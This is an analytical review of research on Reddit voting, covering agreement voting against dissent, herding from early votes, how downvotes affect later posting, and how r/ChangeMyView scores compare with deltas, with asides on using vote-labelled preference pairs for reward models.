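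Efstratiou cites other work in which users did vote on opposing opinions. Phadke, Samory and Mitra studied people who eventually left a community of believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory. Before they left, their dissenting comments began to receive lower scores. Following the same people over time controls for some differences between authors, though someone who is losing patience with a group may also start writing more sharply. On Twitter, which had no downvotes, Garimella and colleagues found that partisan content drew more engagement than neutral or bipartisan content.

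### What moderators and users report

Votes don't show why people cast them, so researchers have also asked moderators. Gilbert interviewed moderators of r/AskHistorians, a strictly run subreddit for history questions. Efstratiou reports that, according to these moderators, visitors mostly upvote comments that look appealing and fit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer upvotes. The moderators are well placed to judge accuracy, but they can't see why people vote, and an accurate answer may get fewer upvotes because it is long, dry or posted late.

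Magu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who discuss gun policy on Reddit, half of whom favoured stricter regulation and half of whom opposed it. About half of them, from both camps, called downvotes an obstacle to talking with the other side. One opponent of gun control said that a person who disagrees keeps losing karma as the discussion goes on and persuades nobody. A liberal gun owner objected that collapsing heavily downvoted threads does nothing to encourage dissent.

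People on both sides had the same complaint, so it is unlikely that one side argues badly. But these were volunteers describing their own experience, and most people would rather believe that readers disliked their opinion than that they wrote a poor comment.

One participant who supported gun control had received mass downvotes in a subreddit that shared that view. The participant attributed them to "brigading", in which people from a hostile community arrive together to downvote a subreddit's posts. If so, the low score reflected disagreement from outsiders, and a majority opinion within the subreddit was scored like dissent.

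### Why so few comments are downvoted

Pew Research Center's 2016 report *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* found few comments with negative scores, although one might expect many if agreement voting is common. Over three months of the US presidential campaign, 91 percent of all Reddit comments had a positive score and only 5 percent had a negative one. Readers downvoted 11 percent of comments that named a presidential candidate. The figure was also 11 percent in general political subreddits, but only 3 percent in subreddits devoted to a single candidate.

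A candidate's subreddit attracts few opponents, so its readers have less to downvote. A low share of downvoted comments therefore doesn't show that the candidate's supporters are more tolerant of dissent. Suppose readers everywhere downvoted 40 percent of dissenting comments and 2 percent of the rest. They would downvote about 3 percent of all comments in a subreddit where dissenters wrote 3 percent of them, and about 11 percent where dissenters wrote 24 percent. These made-up rates reproduce both of Pew's figures without any difference in how people vote.

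Pew also raises the possibility that moderators of candidate subreddits removed critical comments or banned the people who wrote them before readers could vote. The count alone doesn't show whether a crowd was friendly or heavily controlled. Telling the two apart would require knowing what share of all the comments people wrote were dissenting, including those that moderators removed.

### Other reasons for a low score

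Dissenters might score badly for reasons other than their views, most obviously their tone. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021) found in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* that people were more toxic when replying to political opponents than to allies. An automated classifier judged comments toxic if they were rude or disrespectful enough to make people likely to leave the discussion. Since dissenters spend much of their time replying to opponents, their comments are probably ruder on average.

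The difference in toxicity between replies to opponents and replies to allies looks too small to affect scores much. In political subreddits, 29.8 percent of replies to opponents were toxic. The rate for replies to allies there was lower, but still above the 24.4 percent for replies to opponents in non-political subreddits, so the gap is about five percentage points at most. Even if a toxic comment scored 10 points lower than a civil one, five more toxic comments in every hundred would lower a dissenter's average score by only half a point.

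Efstratiou's results are also evidence against tone as a general explanation, because the participants in r/ChangeMyView were less hostile than their peers in most comparisons and still scored lower. In r/The_Donald, hateful comments were among the most popular. Rudeness toward readers may well lose a commenter votes, but rudeness toward people the readers dislike seems to do little harm and may even help.

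Dissenters may also be downvoted because they are new. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) points out that newcomers to a subreddit can attract downvotes because they don't know its rules, but acknowledges that some people get negative feedback because the community is hostile to them, not because they behaved badly. Inexperience can't easily explain Efstratiou's gap, since the matched users had been active for about as long and about as often. It is a more plausible explanation in r/climateskeptics, where someone who defends climate science is likely to be an outsider, and Oswald and Bright did not adjust for how long posters had belonged to the subreddit.

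Moderators complicate every comparison, because they decide what voters get to see. Zhao and colleagues calculated the share of posts that moderators removed in each of twelve political subreddits during 2022 and 2023. The shares ranged from 16.0 percent in r/conspiracy to 41.5 percent in r/ChangeMyView, with a median of 31.9 percent. Most of the removed posts may have broken ordinary rules, and the figures don't show how many expressed dissent.

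Deleting posts could bias the scores in either direction. If moderators delete the rudest dissent first, the remaining dissent scores higher, which makes the community look more welcoming than it is. But if they delete a post within minutes, few people have a chance to upvote it, which could make dissent look unpopular. Oswald and Bright addressed the second problem by including deleted posts, about 8 percent of the total, and adjusting for deletion. Deleted posts scored about 45 percent lower than others, but the large penalty for opposing views remained after the adjustment.

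Rudeness seems the weakest of these explanations, while quality and relevance to the subreddit remain the hardest to rule out. The evidence for a penalty is strongest when a contribution challenges the community's defining belief. Any penalty is small for people who are merely more open to other views than their peers.

### When scores are used to infer politics

The r/politics studies used scores to help decide which side a user was on, and other researchers have done the same. Rajadesingan and colleagues counted someone as left-leaning only if the person commented more and had a higher average score in left-leaning subreddits than in right-leaning ones, and if the average in left-leaning subreddits was above 1. They used the same rule, with the sides reversed, to identify right-leaning users.

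If a researcher uses such a rule and then finds that conservatives score well in r/Conservative, that result is partly due to how the rule assigned the labels. The rule can also hide dissent within an ideological group.

Suppose 100 conservatives comment in the subreddit, and 20 of them oppose a tariff that the rest support. Downvotes give 15 of these critics negative average scores. If a researcher keeps only people with positive averages, 85 conservatives remain, and only five of them oppose the tariff. The community then looks more united than it is, and much kinder to dissenters.

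In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could work out a person's party from their comments. They needed users whose party they could be fairly sure of, so they collected everyone who had commented on popular posts in r/Conservative and r/democrats, then dropped those with negative average scores. This removed 649 of 5,734 people (11 percent) from r/Conservative and 721 of 18,736 (4 percent) from r/democrats. Some of those removed were surely visitors from the other party, but others may have been members with unpopular opinions.

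Lee and colleagues checked their labels by asking five people to guess users' parties from samples of their comments. The majority guess matched the label 92 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the users they kept were mostly real partisans, as their study required. The check covered only users who had passed the filter, so it isn't evidence about who was excluded.

They also found that requiring higher average scores made little difference to the language model's results. It may therefore be possible to identify people's party mostly from where they comment, and a study of voting could perhaps drop the score rule. Dropping it would add some visitors from the other side to the sample, but it would also bring back the users with the lowest scores, including any whom voters had punished for dissent.

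## How early votes and discouraged authors thin out dissent

The first few votes on a comment can influence all the later ones, though the final score doesn't show the order in which they arrived. Readers usually see the running total before they vote, and on Reddit the votes so far also help decide how high a comment appears. Authors see the total too, and may write more, less or differently because of it. Both processes could turn a modest majority among voters into a much larger majority among the comments people read.

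### Experiments with random first votes

Herding is hard to detect in ordinary data because a comment with several early upvotes may simply be good. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor avoided this problem by assigning first votes at random. MIT News reports that the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site that works much like Reddit.

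A random upvote on a comment made the next person who saw it 32 percent more likely to upvote it. Comments given a random upvote ended with scores 25 percent higher on average than untouched comments, and were 30 percent more likely to reach a very high score. Random downvotes attracted further downvotes, but also extra upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting a judgement they thought unfair. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the two reactions cancelled out, so downvoted comments ended with about the same scores they would have had anyway.

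The upvotes could have worked by changing readers' opinions or by attracting more people who tend to upvote. The researchers could check this because they had repeated votes from the same users. Both kinds of random vote led more people to vote, but Taylor reports little evidence that they drew in a different type of voter. The proportion of upvotes changed within groups of users, so some readers apparently judged a comment differently after seeing its score. The site also listed comments by time rather than popularity, so an extra upvote could not move a comment up the page. The 25 percent effect therefore comes mainly from the score that readers saw.

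Herding varied by topic. Random upvotes had a lasting effect on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Nobody has established why, but Matthew Jackson, a Stanford economist, suggested that herding may depend on how subjective or emotional the issue is, which would make political threads especially vulnerable.

### The same idea on Reddit

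Glenski and Weninger ran two similar experiments on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program gave the newest post on the site an upvote, a downvote or no vote, at once or after a delay of up to an hour. Another program did the same for the newest comment on the top post in the "rising" list. Four days later, the researchers recorded each final score and subtracted their own vote.

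| | Random upvote | Random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Posts (93,019) | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Comments (96,486) | No significant change | −37.4% |

These averages depend heavily on a few very high scores. At least half of the posts finished with 2 points or fewer, and most comments never received a vote. Posts given a random upvote were 24.6 percent more likely than untouched posts to reach 2,000 points, while comments given a random downvote were 46.6 percent less likely than untouched comments to do so. Upvotes probably helped comments a little too. They didn't significantly change the average score, but they did raise comments' scores in tests based on ranks, which a few huge scores cannot dominate. Timing mattered more for comments than for posts, and an upvote delayed by an hour had no clear effect on a comment.

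The 37.4 percent figure for comments is less reliable than the results for posts. Each item was supposed to have an equal chance of getting an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The posts split almost evenly, with 30,796 to 31,225 in each group. But 35,704 comments got an upvote, 31,830 got a downvote and 28,952 got no vote, and a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. Either the program didn't assign the votes evenly or some comments went missing from the data. If comments were more likely to go missing from one group than another, the comparison is biased. The paper also gives a larger total of 128,316 comments, which is exactly the sum of the three groups with the downvoted group counted twice.

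### Why a downvote hurt more on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger attribute the disagreement about downvotes mainly to ranking. On the site that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied, a downvoted comment kept its position, so readers who thought the vote unfair could still find it and upvote it. On Reddit, a downvoted comment moves down the page. In a thread with more than 200 comments, one downvote may be enough to push it out of the default view, so that few readers who might upvote it ever see it.

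The formula behind Reddit's "best" order makes this more plausible. A comment with three upvotes and no downvotes has a lower bound of 0.53. Another upvote raises that to 0.60, but a downvote instead cuts it to 0.36, below the 0.42 of a comment with only two upvotes. Once a comment has a few upvotes, a downvote therefore lowers its bound more than another upvote raises it.

The other site also had friendships between users, while Reddit users are mostly strangers. Duncan Watts, a researcher known for earlier experiments on social influence, told MIT News that "friends" appeared to step in to correct the negative votes. He also wondered whether people on that site were unusually positive in general. General positivity can't easily explain the difference, since most votes on Reddit are also upvotes.

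Nobody has settled the question by running the experiment on one site and changing only the order of the comments. However, Glenski and Weninger cite a related experiment in which Lerman and Hogg asked people to rate the same items in different orders. When the most popular items came first, small early differences led to very inconsistent final results, which fits the idea that position accounts for much of the effect.

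Redditors don't seem to notice any of this. They said in a survey cited by Glenski and Weninger that other people's votes had little influence on their own.

### What herding could do to a dissenting comment

None of these experiments randomised the opinion in the comment, so they don't directly measure the effect on dissent, but their results can give a rough idea of its size. Suppose the first voter always votes by agreement, and this vote changes the final score as much as a randomly assigned one did. In a community where 60 percent hold the majority view, a dissenting comment then has a 60 percent chance of starting with a downvote, compared with 40 percent for a comment expressing the majority view.

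On Reddit, a first downvote multiplies a comment's final score by 0.626, while a first upvote leaves it unchanged. If a majority comment has a 60 percent chance of a first upvote and a dissenting comment has a 40 percent chance, their expected scores are 85 percent (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.626) and 78 percent (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.626) of their usual scores. The first vote alone therefore puts the dissenting comment about 9 percent behind.

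| Effects taken from | Dissent's shortfall, 60–40 community | Dissent's shortfall, 80–20 community |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | 4% | 13% |
| Posts on Reddit | 3% | 9% |
| Comments on Reddit | 9% | 24% |

These shortfalls add to the gap that agreement voting creates directly. They include only the first vote's effect, and the second and third votes probably influence later readers too. But real first voters often vote on quality, which would make the shortfalls smaller.

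The calculation assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that a downvote affects dissenting comments the same way it affects others. On the unnamed site, downvoted comments recovered because other readers upvoted them to offset the downvote. Fewer readers would do that for a comment that 80 percent of them disagree with, so a downvote could do lasting harm to a dissenting comment even if it does none to an ordinary one.

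### What people do after a bad score

Herding affects comments that already exist. Votes may also affect which comments people write next, and here the evidence conflicts.

In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) studied complete records of 42 million comments and 140 million votes from the comment sections of CNN, the right-wing news site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. They paired commenters who had written a similar number of comments, had similar voting records and had just posted comments of similar predicted quality. In each pair, one of these comments had then done well with voters and the other badly. There were 35,640 such pairs on CNN.

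Authors whose comments did badly posted about 30 percent more often afterwards, compared with 20 percent more for authors whose comments did well. Authors who received no votes posted about 15 percent less often and were the most likely to leave. In the week after a bad result, authors downvoted other people more than they had the week before.

Cheng and colleagues also concluded that these authors wrote worse comments. This conclusion is less convincing because they measured quality with a model that predicts a comment's share of upvotes from its word pairs. If readers vote by agreement, the model will tend to give low scores to phrases typical of an unpopular opinion. A dissenter who responds to criticism by stating the same view more plainly could then seem to be writing worse. The model did explain about a quarter of the variation in human ratings of 171 comments, which is more than the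 votes themselves explained, but that still leaves a lot of room for error.

Later comments by the same authors also got fewer upvotes than expected from their wording. On CNN, the share of upvotes was 48 percentage points lower than expected when the author continued in the same thread. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the community had turned against the person. But the same thing would happen if an author kept defending an unpopular position to the same audience, even if no one remembered their name. The effect was much weaker in other threads, which fits this simpler explanation.

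In this study, a "bad" result meant being in the bottom quarter for share of upvotes, among comments with at least ten votes. The cut-off was 73 percent on CNN and 96 percent on Breitbart, so a Breitbart comment with 20 upvotes and one downvote counted as bad. The results are therefore better evidence about comments that were less popular than usual than about comments voted below zero.

#### A closer look at lost karma

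Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram at the University of Michigan followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments, according to *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026). Their comparison relies on the fact that people pay most attention to the first digit of a number, so a fall in karma from 101 to 99 is more noticeable than an equal fall from 102 to 100.

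Users with the more noticeable loss posted more afterwards. They stayed in the communities that had downvoted them and tried new ones. According to Fong, the extra posting lasted until their karma recovered, which suggests that they were trying to repair their reputations. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026), reports no evidence that negative feedback drives people away.

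The researchers also measured the strength of feeling in each comment. When an intensely worded comment's score fell below zero, its author tended to write more mildly about the same topic the next time. They compared these comments with others by the same person that had lost points without their scores changing sign, which rules out many differences between people as explanations.

This is good evidence that a noticeable downvote doesn't usually silence someone who already comments, but weaker evidence that dissent survives. In a community that votes by agreement, the easiest way to recover karma is to say things the community agrees with. A dissenter may therefore post more comments but fewer dissenting ones.

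The softening result has a similar problem. University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* notes that it applies only if users mention the topic again. The comparison leaves out people who drop the subject altogether, even though they have stopped voicing the opinion that voters disliked. The measure also captures how strongly people write, not which side they take, so someone who moves from "this tax is theft" to "I'm not sure about this tax" may be more polite, less convinced or just more careful. The researchers say the findings may not carry over to emotional subjects such as politics and religion.

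Commenters who soften their wording aren't necessarily in a better mood. In a sample of frequent commenters in Reddit's three most popular subreddits in October 2018, vote scores predicted the emotion in later comments for only 14.5 percent of users. These users tended to write more positively after upvotes and more negatively after downvotes. Downvoted comments in these subreddits attracted more engagement than upvoted ones, as opposing posts did in r/climateskeptics. That attention gives some people a reason to keep commenting.

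#### What approval does

Upvotes may add to the effect of downvotes by encouraging the majority to write more. The best evidence for this comes from a randomised experiment with Reddit's Gold Award, a badge that one user could give another. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, researchers anonymously gave the award to posts by 905 randomly chosen users over two months. Recipients then wrote longer posts and posted more often, especially if they were new to the community. They also stuck more closely to what they had done before.

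An award is rarer and more flattering than an upvote, and these were creative posts, not political arguments. But if upvotes have even a weak version of the same effect, they would lead people with popular opinions to write more of the same. The majority's share of the conversation could then grow even if no dissenters left.

### Who never speaks, and who leaves

All of this evidence comes from people who have already posted, so it can't show whether downvotes deter people who only read. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, could observe silent users because they recruited the participants themselves. They randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private subreddits, gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks in 2024, and surveyed them every week. 331 of them wrote at least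 one comment.

Participants who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were more likely to stay silent. Among participants who did comment, those with the same impressions tended to comment more, as did those who saw a larger gap between their own opinions and the group's. An unpleasant atmosphere may therefore keep many people out while encouraging a few of the most determined to argue more.

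Oswald and colleagues also found that people whose earlier comments had higher average scores wrote more the next day, with a noticeable jump at a score of 1, where upvotes and downvotes balance. This seems to contradict the Michigan result. *Inequalities in online discourse*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes the pattern as a measurable effect of social feedback, but the votes weren't randomly assigned and the analysis was exploratory. Keen participants may simply write more and better comments. The subreddits were also mostly liberal and very civil, with few real dissenters to observe.

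The experiment did randomise payments and reminders to stay civil. Paying people $2 for each day they commented spread participation more evenly, though a small group still dominated. The reminders made no detectable difference. If even money changes the pattern only moderately, a few upvotes probably won't bring many silent readers into a conversation.

People who lose faith in a community's central belief may leave for reasons that have little to do with votes. Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2021), in *Characterizing Social Imaginaries and Self-Disclosures of Dissonance in Online Conspiracy Discussion Communities*, examined 1.2 million posts and comments from 12 subreddits devoted to QAnon. Users who expressed doubts later contributed less and eventually left. The falling scores that Efstratiou reports for their dissenting comments may have pushed them out, but someone who no longer believes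 in QAnon has little reason to stay in a QAnon forum, even if others treat them kindly. Efstratiou also found that people who left r/ChangeMyView had a somewhat larger share of downvoted comments, but again the downvotes may not be why they left.

#### Speaking differently among allies

People can also stay in a community and keep their politics to themselves. Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel (2025), in *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company*, looked for signs of this in comments that 1.1 million left-wing and right-wing Reddit users wrote between 2006 and 2022. They compared subreddits dominated by one side with non-political ones such as r/Music and r/Parenting, where most users don't take part in partisan communities. For each group and setting, they trained a model that places words close together if people use them in similar ways. They used these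 models to measure how strongly the words linked to each political side were also linked to good and evil.

This connection was about equally strong in both settings for left-wing users, with correlations of 0.24 among allies and 0.25 in mixed company. For right-wing users, the correlation fell from 0.40 among allies to 0.12 in mixed company. Mamakos and colleagues suggest that right-wing users may censor themselves when they aren't among allies, though they might also be more inclined to follow the norms of non-political forums.

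The drop may also be partly an artefact. In mixed settings, the ten words that right-wing users most associated with the left included "zoo", "hostel" and "waterloo", so the model may have detected little if any political content there. The researchers measured the language of people who comment in both settings, but they didn't examine votes or whether anyone chose to stay silent. The result is compatible with a fear of downvotes but gives little direct support for it.

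### Silenced, provoked or moderated

For people who already comment regularly, the evidence suggests that downvotes prompt more posting rather than silence, at least in the short term. Cheng and colleagues and the Michigan researchers both found more posting after negative feedback, using different sites and quite different methods. Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, add tentative support, finding that people wrote fewer reviews after a restaurant review site disabled downvotes. The contrary results, from Oswald and colleagues and from the communities that people left, rely on comparisons in which votes could easily be a symptom of something else.

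Authors may also moderate their tone, but the evidence for this comes from one set of Reddit users and may not apply to political disagreements. It is still unknown whether downvotes keep silent readers from ever commenting. To test this, an experiment would have to vary the scores newcomers see on dissenting comments and record which newcomers later write one.

Being ignored may do more to thin out dissent than being downvoted. Suppose 30 of every 100 comments in a community are dissenting, and authors respond as they did on the four news sites. If voters downvote all the dissenters and upvote everyone else, the dissenters write 30 percent more and the others 20 percent more, so the dissenting share rises to 32 percent. If the dissenting comments instead get no votes, their authors write 15 percent less and the share falls to 23 percent. Herding and discouragement could work together in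 this way, with early downvotes hiding a comment and the lack of further response discouraging its author.

Commenters' reactions affect what later readers see and what datasets contain. If the commenter whose soap answer lost to salt in the cast-iron subreddit gives up, the next thread about a dirty pan may contain only salt answers. Newcomers would see an apparent consensus, and a developer who collected pairs of answers from that thread would get two versions of the same advice.

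If the commenter becomes more cautious, the next answer might say that salt is best but a drop of soap probably won't hurt. That answer could score well and even be the winner in a preference pair. But readers would no longer see a clear statement that the soap rule is wrong, and a reward model would learn from an answer that half agrees with it.

If the commenter is provoked, they post soap answers in five more threads. Readers who scroll far enough see both sides, which is better for them than silence. But the regulars downvote all five answers, and a developer can turn each one into another pair in which the soap answer loses.

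## r/ChangeMyView: what the crowd upvotes and what changes a mind

Because r/ChangeMyView records deltas as well as scores, researchers can compare the arguments its audience likes with the ones that change the original poster's mind.

### The forum's rules

Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) describe the subreddit's rules in *Winning Arguments*. The original poster must state an opinion, explain the reasons for it in at least 500 characters and respond to challengers fairly promptly. Anyone who replies directly to the post must challenge some part of the view or ask a clarifying question. The rules exclude neutral comments and simple agreement, according to The Next Web (2019). People who reply further down the thread may agree with anyone.

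To award a delta, the poster replies to the comment with the symbol Δ and explains how their view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard of the users with the most deltas. Other readers can also give deltas, but Tan and colleagues counted only those from the original poster.

Readers can vote on all of these comments as they would elsewhere on Reddit, so a comment can have a high score and no delta, or a delta and a low score.

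A direct reply has to disagree with the poster, but the audience may already agree with the reply. If someone argues that cities should ban pet dogs, most readers will probably side with the replies, so when they upvote a good argument they are also upvoting what they already believed. If someone argues that cities need more parks, most readers will probably side with the poster, so nearly every direct reply dissents from the majority view. Threads like the one about parks are the real test of whether an audience downvotes arguments that persuade the poster.

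### What wins a delta

Tan and colleagues collected the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015 and set aside about the last four months for a final test. The remaining 18,363 discussions contained about 1.1 million posts and comments by nearly 70,000 people. Even among discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and a response from the poster, about 70 percent ended without a delta.

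In discussions where at least ten people challenged the poster, the first two challengers were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The advantage remained when the researchers looked only at first-time participants, which suggests it wasn't just due to experienced debaters replying sooner.

Persistence helped only up to a point. Challengers who replied to the poster five times in one exchange succeeded about once in 3,000 cases, and none of the 129 who replied more than five times won a delta. Posters were more likely to change their minds when more people challenged them. However, several people pursuing the same line of argument succeeded less often than one person who wrote the same number of replies. Posters therefore seem to respond more to the variety of arguments than to being outnumbered, although weak arguments may also attract more participants.

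#### Matched replies

To study wording, the researchers matched each successful argument with an unsuccessful one under the same post. They chose the unsuccessful argument whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary, which they measured as

Similarity = (distinct words found in both replies) / (distinct words found in either)

after removing common words such as "the" and "of". Opening replies had to contain at least 50 words, and the poster had to have kept responding after at least three failed attempts, so that the poster had probably seen the unsuccessful arguments too. This produced 3,456 pairs for developing a prediction method and 807 for the final test.

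In one pair, the poster believed that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. One challenger asked who would decide what counted as reckless and how insurers would settle claims. The other, who won the delta, described driving at 65 miles an hour and coming up on a car doing 40, with barely any time to react.

Random guessing would pick the winning reply half the time. In the final test, a "bag-of-words" method, which counts the words in each reply and ignores their order, was right 59.6 percent of the time. A method based only on the overlap between each reply's words and the original post's was right 65.1 percent of the time, about 44 more of the 807 pairs. Winning replies tended to be longer, but the overlap method worked nearly as well when the researchers cut both replies to the same length.

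The best predictor of a winning reply was its use of content words that the poster had not used, which may indicate new information or a new perspective. Winning replies also had more links, more hedges such as "it could be the case", and calmer language. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features causes people to change their minds, and their method still picked the wrong reply about a third of the time. But the pattern is roughly what one would expect if posters reward arguments they hadn't considered, whereas an audience that votes by agreement would reward arguments it already accepts.

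### Can the score stand in for persuasion?

In *Is This Post Persuasive?*, Wei, Liu and Li (2016) measured persuasiveness by score. They considered deltas too rare for this purpose and noted that a good argument may fail to change anyone's mind. Their data covered 1,785 threads with more than 100 comments each, mostly from 2014. Only 2,056 of the 374,472 comments (0.5 percent) had a delta.

To justify the substitution, they reported that 78.7 percent of comments with deltas scored above the median for their thread. This is weaker agreement than the figure suggests, because the median was usually low. About 57 percent of all comments scored 1 or less, so a comment in a typical thread needed only 2 points to beat the median, and about 43 percent of all comments scored at least 2.

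If scores were distributed the same way in threads with deltas, comments above the median score were about five times as likely to have a delta as the rest. Despite this strong association, the score isn't a good substitute for deltas. Threads with at least one delta had an average of 2.3 comments with deltas out of about 210, so around 98 percent of the comments above the median had none. About 440 comments changed someone's mind without scoring above the median. SHP includes pairs from r/ChangeMyView and labels them by score, so a comment that changed the poster's mind can be ranked below one that didn't.

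#### Why scores and deltas overlap

Wei and colleagues interpret both signals as reflecting the quality of the argument. This is surely part of the explanation, since a clear and relevant comment should appeal to both the poster and the audience. But the overlap could also have several other causes.

Commenting early raises both a comment's score and its chance of earning a delta. In Wei and colleagues' data, comments posted after the first 30 averaged less than 1 point. The researchers also tried to predict which of a thread's first ten comments would score highest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect choice, random ordering got 0.258, ranking by time of arrival got 0.460, and their best system, which also used the text, the replies and the author's reputation, got 0.521. Arrival time alone provided about three quarters of the best system's improvement over random ordering.

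Early entry could create some of the overlap between score and deltas, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the first fifth of comments are three times as likely to win deltas as the rest, and 90 percent of them beat the median score, compared with 31 percent of later comments. Suppose also that score and deltas are unrelated among comments that arrive at the same time. Early comments would then win 43 percent of the deltas, and 56 percent of all delta-winning comments would beat the median (0.43 × 0.90 + 0.57 × 0.31). Under these assumptions, early entry explains more than a third of the difference between the 43 percent of winning comments expected to beat the median by chance and the 78.7 percent observed.

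The delta itself may also attract votes. Later readers can see the poster's award and DeltaBot's confirmation under the winning comment. A single random upvote can raise a comment's final score, so a visible delta might well do the same. Wei and colleagues used final scores, which include votes from before and after the delta.

Tan and colleagues note that upvotes affect the order in which replies appear, so posters may be more likely to read the ones the audience already likes. In that case, upvotes also influence which replies earn deltas, and a delta isn't fully independent of the audience's opinion.

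Finally, agreement voting could produce the overlap by itself if many posters hold unpopular opinions. In the thread about banning dogs, the audience upvotes replies that defend dogs, and any delta for a direct reply will probably go to one of them. Upvotes and deltas then go to the same replies even if no reader voted on the quality of the argument. Wei and colleagues didn't record whether the audience agreed with each poster, so their figure can't separate this explanation from the others.

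### Kinds of argument that voters and posters reward

Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, compared deltas and scores more directly. They analysed 5.8 million replies on r/ChangeMyView and identified six kinds of argument from words and phrases that tend to occur together. For comments dominated by each kind, they calculated how the chance of a delta and the score differed from the average. The deltas they counted include some awarded by readers other than the original poster.

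| Main kind of argument | Chance of a delta (average 1.35%) | Score (average 2.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and examples | +23.0% | +0.19 |
| Personal experience | +19.7% | +0.29 |
| Probability | +15.4% | −0.01 |
| Definitions | −18.5% | −0.14 |
| Relevance and assumptions | −19.4% | −0.10 |
| Certainty and proof | −20.2% | −0.24 |

Voters and people who give deltas mostly favoured the same kinds of argument. The main exception was arguments about what is likely or typical, which won more deltas than average but did not score higher. Arguments from personal experience had the largest advantage in score, yet the users who won deltas most reliably tended to argue more impersonally and concretely.

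Different audiences also rewarded different arguments. On Less Wrong, a forum where probability is a favourite subject, comments dominated by arguments about probability scored 0.37 points below the average of 3.53. On r/ChangeMyView, such comments scored about the same as others. The comments may have differed in quality, but the contrast is a reason not to treat one community's votes as a general measure of good argument.

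This is better evidence than Wei and colleagues' single percentage because it shows where scores and deltas differ. Its main limitation is that it covers how people argue but not which side they take. A personal story in favour of gun control and one against it count as the same kind of argument, even if the audience loves one and hates the other. The comparison also uses averages across groups of comments, so the personal stories that won deltas may not be the ones that scored well.

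To measure the penalty for dissent, a study would need to label each poster's view as popular or unpopular with the audience, then compare the scores of delta-winning comments in the two kinds of thread. If those comments scored much lower when they opposed the audience's view, even after allowing for how early they were posted, the most likely reason would be that people vote according to whether they agree.

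### Shared values and concessions

Recent studies have looked more closely at what persuades posters and suggest that agreement matters to them too. Several use the old discussions that Tan and colleagues collected. *I understand your perspective* (2026) gives a good reason to use them: language models can't have written any comments from before 2016.

In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) asked whether people are more easily persuaded by someone who shares their values. They used a language model to rate posts and comments on 19 values, such as achievement and concern for others, and studied exchanges between the poster and a single challenger.

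Challengers were slightly more likely to win a delta if the values they usually expressed in other threads were close to the poster's. An increase of one standard deviation in the distance between their values went with about 8 percent lower odds. The distance in the challenger's first reply made no significant difference, but by the end of the conversation the same increase went with about 32 percent lower odds. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest that successful challengers gradually emphasise what matters to the poster.

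The 32 percent figure is hard to interpret. It covers the whole conversation, during which the poster may also have moved toward the challenger, so the closer match could be a result of persuasion as well as a cause. Successful conversations were also longer, and the analysis did not adjust for length. The 8 percent figure avoids this problem because it uses what challengers wrote in other threads, but the effect is small.

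Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, used language models to label ten rhetorical strategies in replies and tested which ones predicted a delta. In their statistical model, conceding points or offering a compromise was most strongly associated with a higher chance of a delta (+0.86), followed by showing empathy (+0.39). Challenging the poster's assumptions and arguments (−0.37) and changing the subject (−0.48) were associated with a lower chance.

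Logic and evidence had a small negative value (−0.16), which seems to conflict with other work. Tan and colleagues found more links in winning replies, and *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* reports that the most successful users were more likely than equally active ones to cite outside evidence. Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that their label may include replies that mention evidence without using it well. People may also concede more when the poster is already wavering, in which case the concession would predict success without causing it.

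If concessions do help, winning a delta and pleasing the audience may sometimes require different comments. Someone who opens with "you're right about the cost" may reassure a poster with an unpopular opinion but annoy readers who think the poster is wrong about everything. This is a guess, because Freeborn and colleagues did not examine scores.

### What deltas miss

A comment without a delta hasn't necessarily failed to persuade. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers nine years of social and political discussions on the forum, with 3,690,687 comments. Posters gave deltas to 38,165 of these and answered another 504,550 without giving one. They apparently never answered the other 85 percent, and may not have read many of them. About 7 percent of the comments they answered won a delta, compared with 1 percent of all comments.

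A delta can also mean different things. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish between abandoning a view, revising it and merely admitting that the other side has a good point, but users give the same symbol for all three. Someone who moves from "ban all cars from cities" to "ban most cars from cities" can give the same delta as someone who now opposes the ban.

Each delta from the original poster is also one person's decision. Posters may give a delta out of politeness or because a false claim persuaded them, or withhold one because they are too embarrassed to admit defeat. A large audience is better able to catch a factual mistake, so a mismatch between the score and the delta doesn't prove that the audience was unfair.

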